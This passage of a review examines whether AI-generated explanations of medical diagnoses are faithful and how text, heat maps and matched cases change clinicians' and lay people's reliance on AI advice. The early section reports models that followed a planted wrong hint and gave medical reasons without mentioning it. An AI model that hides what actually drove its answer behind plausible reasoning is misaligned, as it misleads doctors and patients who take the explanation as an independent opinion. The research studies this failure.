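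Random variation, by contrast, inflates the measured effect of removing a concept. When asked the same question ten times, a small medical model called OpenBioLLM gave a consistent answer in only 73% of runs. Removing a concept changed its answer 28% of the time, which is about what chance alone would produce if the later queries were equally random.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed facts instead of deleting them. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they replaced "acute" with "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, still explained how to treat the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 models, 72.9% of edits to a patient's age or sex, a negation or the severity of a condition left the model's answer unchanged and were not mentioned in its explanation.

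This doesn't mean that 72.9% of the explanations were unfaithful. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was often reasonable. An explanation can also reasonably leave out a detail that doesn't affect the answer, such as a change in the patient's age.

Two further tests by Xu, Gao and colleagues are more convincing. When they corrupted the written steps and let the models continue from there, accuracy hardly changed. The models did just as well without writing any steps. These models evidently didn't need the steps to answer the questions, so there is little reason to read the steps as a record of how they reached their answers. Most of the models were small, however, and they may have been able to answer the questions from memory. Steps might matter more in a case that has to be worked out.

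*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three much stronger models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 exam questions. The models had to quote the words in the question that supported each step. Blanking out one quotation changed the answer only about 10% of the time. The objection about overlapping clues applies here too.

Their other main test avoids that objection because they supplied the cause of the answer. They added a line to the prompt saying that a wrong option was correct.

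| | Accuracy without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% |

When the hint was wrong, Claude's explanations mentioned it in 51% of cases. The other two models' explanations almost never did, and gave medical reasons for an answer that usually came from the hint. A doctor could easily run into this problem if she types that she suspects pneumonia. The model may return good reasons for pneumonia without mentioning her suggestion, and she may take them for an independent second opinion. Her hunch would probably influence the model less than a statement that one option is correct, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

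Not every cue misleads models. In the same study, example questions whose correct answer was always option B had almost no effect, although similar patterns had misled older models.

These results fit earlier work that Afolabi and colleagues summarise. In 2025, the MedOmni-45° benchmark tested medical models with seven kinds of hints, and none combined strong performance with safe handling of the hints. Another 2025 study replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers". Every model's accuracy fell substantially, which suggests they had relied partly on familiar patterns. Outside medicine, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) also used hints to test whether explanations leave out what drove the answer.

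A doctor can run a crude version of the deletion test herself. If the text bases the diagnosis on one laboratory value, she can leave that value out and ask again in a new chat. An unchanged answer would show that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the value, though it wouldn't prove that the model had ignored it.

### Radiologists with three kinds of advice from GPT-4

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's explanations improve doctors' decisions, regardless of whether the explanations are faithful. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis instead of choosing from options. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone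 or with one of three kinds of text from GPT-4, none of which included a confidence figure.

| What radiologists saw | Number of radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – |
| Plain answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five diagnoses with reasons | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
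| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the step-by-step text clearly improved on working alone. It also beat the plain answer by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 points. The plain answer averaged 63 words and often included a short reason, so it wasn't quite a bare output. The step-by-step text was three times as long.

The researchers also measured how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, this means the first diagnosis on it.

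| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Plain answer | List | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The list did badly, although doctors routinely draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Its first diagnosis was often wrong, and radiologists usually gave that diagnosis anyway. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. For the woman with the eye mass, the correct diagnosis wasn't on the list. The text gave a different cancer as the best fit and gave reasons why each of the other four options was less likely.

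Probabilities for several diagnoses helped in the skin study by Tschandl and colleagues. But in that study the list covered every diagnosis participants could choose, and the percentages showed how close the other diagnoses were to the most likely one.

### Did the steps help radiologists catch mistakes?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians identify and correct a model's errors, but their figures support this only when the steps are compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time with the steps. With the plain answer, they followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether its short reason was right. These percentages are consistent with 28 of 92 judgements (30%) with the steps and 34 of 120 (28%) with the plain answer overall.

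The advantage over the plain answer came from cases where GPT-4 was right. Asking for steps gave GPT-4 one more correct diagnosis, 16 out of 20 instead of 15. Radiologists also followed correct advice slightly more often with the steps, about 92% of the time against 89%. Together, these two differences account for the whole gap:

16/20 × 92.4% − 15/20 × 88.9% = 73.9% − 66.7% = 7.2 points

About 4.5 of the 7.2 points come from the extra correct diagnosis and 2.7 from the greater willingness to follow correct advice. Together these account for all 7.2 points, so the two groups must have done about equally well on the cases GPT-4 got wrong.

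To check whether the quality of the advice explained the result, the researchers ran one analysis on only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally good in all three formats. Radiologists scored 89.6% with the plain answer, 94.0% with the steps and 95.8% with the list, against 77.6% without AI. The steps no longer had a significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues reasonably object that this removes the cases where the format mattered most. Judging from the percentages, only eight cases were left, almost certainly all with correct advice, so the analysis has little power and can't show whether the format helps radiologists catch errors.

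Another analysis kept all 20 cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. With the steps, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times those with the plain answer, a significant difference. But when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills instead, the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). The steps may well have made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice. That would be useful, since doctors often reject correct advice, but it is a different benefit from the one the paper claims.

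It's also doubtful that the radiologists examined the reasoning closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 94.0% of the time if its reasoning steps were faulty and 90.8% of the time if they were sound. If the radiologists had been using the steps to check the diagnosis, errors in the steps should have made them less likely to follow it.

GPT-4 alone did better than any of the groups, so radiologists who copied every step-by-step diagnosis would have scored higher than those who used their judgement. This result comes from 20 quiz cases and is weak evidence about a normal day's scans.

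### Text tied to marks on the image

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system with a closer link between text and prediction. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images of moles with characteristics from a fixed list, such as thick lines or black dots near the edge, and the researchers trained a network to detect them. The system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma characteristics. It names the characteristics it found, without using a language model, and outlines where it found each one using Grad-CAM.

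The text is faithful about the last step, because the characteristics it lists are the ones that decided the diagnosis, but it can't show how the network detected them. A network that had learned to output "grey patterns" whenever an image contained ink would produce a convincing but misleading list. The outline would help if it fell on the ink, because a dermatologist would look there for grey patterns and find none.

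In a test of the system, 116 clinicians diagnosed moles first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis and its explanation.

| | Alone | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (average for melanomas and nevi) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

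The AI's diagnosis improved clinicians' accuracy by about six points. Adding the explanation improved it by another 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. The explanation also made clinicians agree with the AI more often overall. Agreement rose more when the AI was wrong, but that increase came from fewer cases and wasn't statistically significant.

Averaged over all images, the explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses from about 7.5 to 7.8 and their trust in the AI from about 6.7 to 7.0, or roughly 3.5% each. Chanda and colleagues emphasise larger increases, of 12.25% for confidence and 17.52% for trust. These are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, which overstate the increase because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only −50%.

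Some of the rise may also be unrelated to the text. Clinicians always saw the explanations last, when they were looking at the same images again, and the final display also showed how certain the AI was.

The same group found a larger gain in accuracy in a second experiment (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images with the AI's diagnosis alone and then again with explanations. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of less than half an image per person. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was statistically significant, but the study had no group that looked at the images twice without explanations, so practice could account for some or all of it.

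The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. They counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot.

| Average fixations per image | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked harder at images where they disagreed with the AI, which is reassuring, but they did so almost as much without an explanation. The two or three extra fixations when an explanation was shown may only reflect that the screen had more to look at.

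For this experiment, the researchers gave the network an additional output layer for the diagnosis, trained partly on images without labelled characteristics. This change made the diagnoses more reliable on new images, but it may have weakened the first system's main advantage. If the new layer works directly from the image, the diagnosis no longer has to be based on the listed characteristics.

### Diagnostic models since GPT-4

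Spitzer and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, and diagnostic models have improved a great deal since then. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports on MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and make a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

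In a Ukrainian report on the study for InternetUA, Sizov (2026) says that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying language models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. He points out that specialists or teams would normally handle such cases, and that the comparison included neither. MAI-DxO's 83% isn't directly comparable to GPT-4's 80% in the radiology experiment, because MAI-DxO had to choose which information to request, while GPT-4 received a finished summary with images.

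Greater accuracy doesn't make the text more faithful. The three models that followed wrong hints had scored 86% to 92% without them. Written reasons also get harder to check as the gap in ability between model and physician grows. MAI-DxO still gets about 17 in 100 of the hardest cases wrong, and a physician who can solve only 36 in 100 alone will often be unable to tell which of its diagnoses are wrong.

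## Text against heat maps on chest X-rays, when advice or explanation is wrong

Kayser and colleagues tested text and heat maps on the same chest X-rays, so their experiment gives fairly direct evidence on whether text persuades doctors more than heat maps do. They also measured how correct the explanations were, which lets readers separate the effect of wrong advice from that of a wrong explanation.

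### What the participants saw

Each case consisted of an X-ray, a line about the patient and one finding that the AI suggested, such as pneumonia. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Depending on the condition, the suggestion came alone, with a Grad-CAM heat map, with a sentence of text, or with both. The text came from a network trained on radiology reports. No condition included a confidence figure.

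The researchers wanted people who could read a chest X-ray but might still need help, so they tested 223 volunteers on three X-rays and excluded practising radiologists. Of the 85 who took part, about 39% were training in radiology and 28% were medical students, according to Kayser's thesis, *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (2025), which describes the experiment more fully.

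Participants didn't know how accurate the AI was, and they saw its advice before giving any answer. Earlier research suggests that both design choices increase reliance on AI. Kayser made them deliberately, so that people would engage with the explanations. But without initial answers, nobody can tell which participants changed their minds because of the advice.

### Scoring the explanations

Three experienced radiologists judged 160 of the AI's suggestions, and the majority decided whether each was right. They also scored the heat map, the text and the two together from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged their scores.

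When radiologists considered the advice right, they scored how correctly the explanation accounted for it. When they considered it wrong, they scored how correctly the explanation pointed to findings that would be relevant to the suggested diagnosis. A high score for an explanation of wrong advice therefore means that the X-ray contains something that could suggest the wrong diagnosis.

The researchers chose 80 of the 160 cases, 56 with right advice and 24 with wrong advice. They left out X-rays where one radiologist was sure of the finding and another saw no sign of it. They split each form's explanations into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half, and named the four combinations of right or wrong advice with a higher- or lower-scoring explanation. In the examples, which come from the paper, an opacity is a pale patch on an X-ray.

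| Name | Advice | Explanation score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Right | Higher | The AI suggests pneumonia. The text describes an opacity low in the right lung, probably collapsed tissue but possibly pneumonia. |
| Confusing | Right | Lower | The AI suggests aspiration (inhaled food or fluid). The text says that patchy opacities at the lung bases may be collapsed tissue, but that aspiration or pneumonia should be considered. |
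| Misleading | Wrong | Higher | The AI suggests bleeding into the air sacs. The text describes opacities near the centre of both lungs and lists fluid, infection, aspiration and bleeding as possible causes. |
| Revealing | Wrong | Lower | The AI suggests collapsed lung tissue. The text attributes streaky opacities at the lung bases to it. |

In the convincing example, the AI's suggestion was pneumonia, but the text described collapsed tissue as more likely. Radiologists' reports often hedge like this, and the network learned from them. The explanation presumably scored well because the text gave the correct location of the opacity.

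"Higher" and "lower" are relative to other explanations of the same form. The radiologists generally scored heat maps higher than text, so a heat map in the lower half could score higher than a text explanation in the upper half.

### Text made wrong advice more persuasive

The accuracies below are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between X-rays.

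| | No explanation | Heat map | Text | Text and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 67.0% | 65.4% | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| Right advice | 73.8% | 71.4% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| Wrong advice | 52.7% | 53.1% | 46.4% | 53.7% |
| Time per X-ray | 36.0 s | 39.6 s | 42.8 s | 43.1 s |

The four conditions did not differ significantly over all cases. Participants in every condition would have scored higher by always agreeing with the AI, which was right 70% of the time.

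When the advice was wrong, people who saw only a text explanation were 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both text and a heat map. The paper reports that they were also 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only a heat map, although the percentages in its chart give a gap of 6.7. Both differences were statistically significant. People who saw only text were also 6.3 points less accurate than people who saw no explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant (p between 0.05 and 0.1), so there is weaker evidence that text is worse than advice alone.

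When the AI's advice was wrong, text explanations alone lowered accuracy. Adding a heat map brought it back to about the level with no explanation (53.7% against 52.7%), so the combination gave little or no extra protection against the AI's mistakes.

Compared with no explanation, text raised scores by 0.7 points when the advice was right and lowered them by 6.3 points when it was wrong. By the net-effect formula, text would do more good than harm only if the AI were right more than 90% of the time. That threshold is rough, because the 0.7-point gain could easily be due to chance.

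Participants nevertheless liked the text best. When they ranked the four versions, text had an average position of 1.85, ahead of the combination (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heat maps (3.11). Slightly more participants ranked the combination first than text (40.0% against 38.9%), and 6.7% ranked heat maps first. On average, participants also guessed that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, though every version had the same accuracy.

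### When the explanation matched the advice

Kayser's thesis gives the accuracy for each of the four combinations:

| | No explanation | Heat map | Text | Text and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing (right advice, higher score) | 77.3% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| Confusing (right advice, lower score) | 70.2% | 64.7% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Misleading (wrong advice, higher score) | 51.0% | 46.8% | 40.9% | 47.6% |
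| Revealing (wrong advice, lower score) | 54.4% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 57.7% |

Kayser and colleagues call an explanation "insightful" when it and the advice are both correct (the convincing cases) or both wrong (the revealing cases). In these cases, people who saw both text and a heat map were right 76.5% of the time, 6.3 percentage points more than people who saw no explanation.

The 6.3-point gain is probably too high. The combination did 5.2 points better than no explanation in convincing cases and 3.3 points better in revealing ones, and no average of those two numbers can be 6.3. The discrepancy probably arose because the researchers sorted the X-rays separately for each form of explanation, by that form's own scores. The insightful group for the combination seems to contain more cases with right advice, which are easier. With the same mix of cases as in the no-explanation group, the gain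 would be about 4.6 points. The paper gives 4.3 points in one passage and 6.3 in another.

The X-rays also differed in difficulty. Without any explanation, people scored 77.3% on the convincing cases and 70.2% on the confusing ones. A clearly visible pneumonia is easier for a doctor to recognise and probably easier for a network to explain.

When an explanation was correct but the advice was wrong, or the reverse, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with heat maps than with no explanation, and 3.9 points lower with heat maps and text combined. Over all 80 cases, these losses cancelled the gains from "insightful" explanations, those that were correct when the advice was correct and wrong when it was wrong. A hospital can't show only the insightful explanations, because identifying them requires knowing whether the advice is right.

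### Which results survive correction

With four conditions and several groups of cases, some differences will look significant by chance, so the Benjamini-Hochberg correction requires smaller p values when there are more comparisons. After the correction, the combination of text and heat maps still did significantly better in the insightful cases than text alone or no explanation, but its advantage over heat maps alone was no longer significant at the 5% level. In the misleading cases, text had lowered accuracy by 10.1 points compared with no explanation, but this difference was also no longer significant.

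The paper's correction for multiple comparisons does not cover the pooled results for wrong advice, including the gaps of 7.3 and 6.2 points. The paper marks both p values as between 0.01 and 0.05. If the correction covered all six pairs of conditions, both values would have to be below about 0.017 to remain significant. But the researchers registered their analysis in advance, and the effect of each form of explanation under wrong advice was one of their main questions. The finding that text causes overreliance is credible, but it needs replication.

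### Why true evidence can support a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a doctor reads that a patient has opacities near the centre of both lungs, possibly caused by bleeding. She looks at the X-ray and finds them there. She has confirmed the description but learned very little about the diagnosis, because fluid or infection could produce the same opacities.

In an invented example, such opacities appear in 90% of patients with bleeding and 80% of similar patients with other lung problems. If the chance of bleeding was 10% before she looked, seeing the opacities raises it to only about 11%. She will probably feel much surer than that, because the AI suggested bleeding and the opacities it cited were really there.

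Citations may have the same effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone and with help from a language model. When they were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a supporting citation and 35% of the time with one. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with supporting citations may also have been harder to recognise as wrong.

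### Why a poor heat map can expose an error

One of Kayser's participants trusted the AI less because the heat map often highlighted areas outside the lungs when the diagnosis concerned the lungs. A reader can spot this error at a glance, with very little knowledge of the disease. A false sentence about streaky opacities at the lung bases reads much like a true one, and a reader who isn't sure what such opacities look like can't easily tell that they are missing from the X-ray.

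The results fit this account. When the advice was wrong and the heat map scored low, people were right 59.4% of the time, compared with 54.4% with no explanation, though no difference among the revealing cases was statistically significant after the correction. Participants who rightly rejected the advice also rated heat maps as more useful when the maps were less correct. This pattern did not appear with text or with the combination.

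People seem to have noticed the quality of text explanations less than the quality of heat maps. When the advice was right, the coefficients in Kayser's model imply that each extra point of explanation correctness multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.3 for heat maps and 1.4 for heat maps with text, but only 1.04 for text alone.

A poor heat map also made people reject correct advice. In the confusing cases, accuracy was 64.7% with a heat map and 70.2% with no explanation. So doubting the AI when its heat map looks odd helps only if odd maps are more common with wrong predictions.

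Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each heat map, they measured how concentrated the heat was on the chest and checked whether this separated correct detections from false alarms. They scored the separation on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

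For the type of network Kayser and colleagues used, the heat maps scored 0.48 at the original hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's confidence scored 0.65 at the original hospital and 0.69 in Hanoi. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the network's detections were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence cut this to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated heat maps cut it to 50.3%.

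The measure is crude because it counts heat on the wrong lung as heat on the chest. A radiologist would notice more, and the radiologists in Kayser's study scored explanations of wrong advice much lower. But they were judging the advice at the same time, and they answered a different question when they thought it was wrong. A doctor who doesn't yet know whether the AI is right may find the maps less informative. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* that a wrong prediction can come with a plausible heat map.

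### Why a heat map might temper text

Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined the visual and written cues to work out when the AI was wrong. They may have done this by noticing conflicts between the two. If the text describes the right lung but the heat map highlights the left, the reader has a reason to doubt the AI. Participants noticed such mismatches, and one complained that the heat map and the comment didn't always have the same focus. But the published analyses don't compare cases where the text and map agreed with cases where they didn't, so they can't show whether conflict caused the improvement.

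An experiment outside medicine counts against this account. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, seeing them made people follow the advice more, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing them did not change people's decisions. Pricing cars is very different from reading X-rays, and the participants saw two predictions rather than two explanations of the same prediction, but people evidently don't always treat a visible conflict as a warning.

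It is also possible that participants who had both text and a heat map relied mostly on the heat map. In the confusing, misleading and revealing cases, accuracy with both was within two points of accuracy with heat maps alone, but differed by six to eight points from accuracy with text alone. This doesn't explain the convincing cases, where participants did better with both than with either alone.

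Alternatively, a heat map may simply lower trust in the AI. Adding one to the text reduced agreement with wrong advice by 7.3 points and with right advice by 2.2. These numbers are consistent with some general scepticism, but the larger drop for wrong advice may mean that people were also telling good advice from bad.

Participants spent 43.1 seconds on an X-ray with text and a heat map and 42.8 seconds with text alone, which gives little support to the idea that a second explanation makes people slow down and think. Testing the text with a heat map from a different patient would help to distinguish between the remaining possible reasons for the improvement. If an irrelevant map reduced overreliance just as much, the improvement would not depend on what the map showed.

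### How far the results extend

The AI always suggested that a finding was present, so all of its wrong advice was false alarms. The experiment therefore can't show whether text would reassure doctors when an AI misses a disease. Real systems may also list several findings, and text about one could distract doctors from another.

The participants included no specialist radiologists, who might reject more of the wrong advice. The model was also weaker than current ones, and its text was short. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), expert radiologists used a newer model that writes out its full reasoning and a structured report. Their average time on an abnormal X-ray fell from about 5.5 minutes to 2.5. When given only a list of findings, they still had to reread the image to locate and describe each one. These experts often reached the AI's conclusion on their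 own, so the test gave few chances to observe overreliance.

Kayser and colleagues also chose cases so that good and bad explanations were about equally common. In practice the mix would differ between systems. Better text might not make wrong advice safer, because a model that describes X-rays more accurately would produce fewer confusing explanations when it is right but more misleading ones when it is wrong.

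Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with doctors. In the closest study, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 33 physicians and medical students chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation or none. On a five-point scale of practical usefulness, a written report scored 3.36 alone, 2.88 with a heat map and 3.88 with a box around the abnormal area. A box may therefore complement text better than a heat map does, at least in doctors' opinion.

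Heat maps alone led to the most false diagnoses in that study, which seems to contradict the findings of Kayser and colleagues. But each participant saw only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis for each form of explanation, so a single difficult X-ray could account for the result.

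## All four forms compared on skin disease, with family doctors and lay people

The skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared all four forms and tested lay people as well as doctors. The chest X-ray experiment included no matched cases or confidence figures, and all its participants had some medical training. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same main results for the journal version as the December 2025 preprint. The finer statistical details here come from the preprint and its supplement.

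### Two tasks, two orders

The 623 lay people first worked through a short tutorial on recognising melanoma. Each then looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each one was a melanoma or a nevus. The AI was right about ten of the moles and wrong about two.

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw a photograph of a skin disease, with no information about the patient, and typed their three most likely diagnoses in order. Most photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that clears up by itself), Lyme disease, or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer that can look like eczema). The AI correctly diagnosed an average of 9.5 of the 12 photographs. A group of 320 medical students did the same task.

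Each participant saw one form of explanation. Some made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The rest saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Only those who began alone have an unaided score to compare with their aided one, so the results for each form seem to come from about half the people who saw it. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 80 lay people and 20 physicians per form.

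### What each form did for lay people

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI. The first three columns of figures are in percentage points. The last two come from applying the net-effect formula to the measured gains and losses.

| Form | Right advice | Wrong advice | Net effect when the AI is 83.3% accurate | AI accuracy below which the advice does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
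| Prediction with confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 | 62% |
| Matched cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

The more a form of explanation helped people when the AI was right, the more it hurt them when the AI was wrong. For every point they gained from right advice, they lost about 1.6 points from wrong advice, and this ratio differed little between the forms. This suggests that the explanations mostly changed how readily people followed the AI and did little to help them tell good advice from bad. The displays gave them little basis for telling the two apart, since the matched cases all had the predicted label and GPT-4V wrote its text to justify the prediction.

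The losses were larger than the gains partly because someone who is right about 70% of the time alone has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

### When text loses its lead

Compared with the prediction and its confidence figure, text added 4.8 points when the advice was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). The two cancel out when the AI's accuracy is

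6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5) = 57.5%

When the AI is 57.5% accurate, text and the prediction with confidence both leave people 1.3 points less accurate than they would be alone. Below that, text does worse than the prediction with confidence, but an AI that poor shouldn't be advising anyone. Judged by average accuracy, text is therefore the better of the two for any AI accurate enough to be worth using.

If each misdiagnosis that the AI causes counts three times as much as each one it prevents, text loses its lead at about 80% accuracy instead of 57.5%. At the 83.3% accuracy in the experiment, all four forms have a net effect within one point of zero, so using the AI would make little difference overall.

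The calculation assumes that the gains and losses stay the same when the AI's accuracy changes. But a weaker AI would also make mistakes on easier photographs, where people can notice them more easily, so the losses would probably be smaller than calculated.

It also assumes the experiment's mix of moles, half of which were melanomas. AI advice raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles and by 0.5 points on melanomas, and the latter gain could be chance. Most of the benefit was therefore fewer false alarms, which would spare people worry and needless appointments but wouldn't find more cancers. The preprint doesn't separate wrong advice about melanomas from wrong advice about harmless moles, so it can't show how many of the losses were missed melanomas.

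The 57.5% break-even point is also very uncertain, because text's extra gain with right advice and its extra loss with wrong advice could each be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.11). If the true extra gain were 2 points and the true extra loss 10, both well within the margins of error, the break-even point would be 83%, the AI's accuracy in the experiment. The evidence is stronger that text made people's accuracy depend more on whether the AI was right. The difference between the effects of right and wrong advice was 34.5 points with text and 23.2 with the prediction and confidence (p = 0.03).

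### Why the text persuaded lay people

Three dermatologists scored each heat map, set of matched cases and text for correctness and for how well it would support a diagnosis. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, lay people improved about 11 points more with text than with heat maps, and about 9 points more than with matched cases. When the advice was wrong but the explanation scored well, they lost 12 points more with text than with heat maps. Kayser and colleagues called such cases misleading, and text did worst in them in their study too. The three differences reported here are the significant results among eight comparisons, so one may be due to chance.

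In one of the photographs that misled people, the AI classified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma. GPT-4V's text said that the two halves of the mole didn't match and that there were problems with its border and colour. A lay person who looks for asymmetry in an irregular mole will find some. According to Xu and colleagues, the generated text rarely described features that were absent, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to make out.

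The experiment's design may have made the text especially convincing. The tutorial taught participants the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and change over time. The researchers told GPT-4V to follow the same rule, leave out any item without visual evidence, and list only criteria it was certain of. Participants therefore saw the checklist they had just learned, filled in with no expression of doubt. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt may have produced a confident tone.

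### Results for the physicians

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and the right diagnosis was among their three in 16.1%. This doesn't mean they were bad doctors. They would normally ask about itching or tick bites, examine the rest of the skin and order tests, and the researchers had chosen diseases that are hard to recognise from a photograph. All four forms of advice improved their scores considerably:

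| Form | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence | +25.8 points | +45.0 points |
| Heat map | +21.6 points | +48.8 points |
| Matched cases | +21.0 points | +43.8 points |
| Text | +17.7 points | +36.9 points |

Text was the most helpful form for lay people on average, but the least helpful for physicians. The 8.1-point gap between text and the prediction with confidence was not significant, however (the 95% interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction to 4.4 in favour of text). Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, writes that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. That is true of their first diagnoses in this sample, but they did best with heat maps when all three diagnoses counted. With about 20 physicians per form, the ranking could easily change in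 another experiment.

The physicians also saw more accurate advice than the model would normally give. The researchers selected photographs so that the model would be right about 79% of the time, but on its test images it averaged 47.8% accuracy over the four main diseases and 14.1% over the 30 others. If the physicians had used a model with 47.8% accuracy in the same way, their average gain on the first diagnosis would have been about 13 points instead of 21.5. The advice shown to lay people was closer to the melanoma model's usual performance, at 83.3% accuracy compared with 85%.

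The sample may also have included people who weren't physicians, or who didn't answer carefully. The researchers recruited partly through online medical platforms, and the physicians' statistical tables include an under-18 age group, which at least one participant must have chosen.

### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

The evidence that physicians resisted or caught the AI's mistakes is weak, mainly because their accuracy was so low that wrong advice could not reduce it much. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient to the mistakes, because wrong advice changed the accuracy of their first diagnosis by no more than 2.1 points with any form of explanation. Zewe goes further and says that clinicians caught the errors.

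Physicians working alone were 11.5% accurate, so even if they had adopted every wrong diagnosis from the AI, their accuracy on those cases could have fallen by only 11.5 points. Lay people started at about 70% and lost 21.1 points with text, more than the physicians could have lost. Both starting figures assume that people working alone did about as well on the cases the AI got wrong as on the others. If those cases were harder, the physicians' accuracy could have fallen by even less.

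Each form has only 50 judgements, from twenty physicians who saw an average of 2.5 wrong predictions each. At 11.5% accuracy, about six of those judgements would have been right before the advice appeared, and a change of 2.1 points amounts to about one answer.

Accuracy also can't show whether physicians followed the advice, since one wrong diagnosis can replace another. Suppose a patient has pityriasis rosea, the physician first types "psoriasis", and the AI suggests Lyme disease. If she changes her answer to Lyme disease, she has followed wrong advice, and the patient may get antibiotics for an infection he doesn't have. Her accuracy is still zero, so the analysis records no harm. Since 88.5% of first diagnoses were wrong, this could have happened often.

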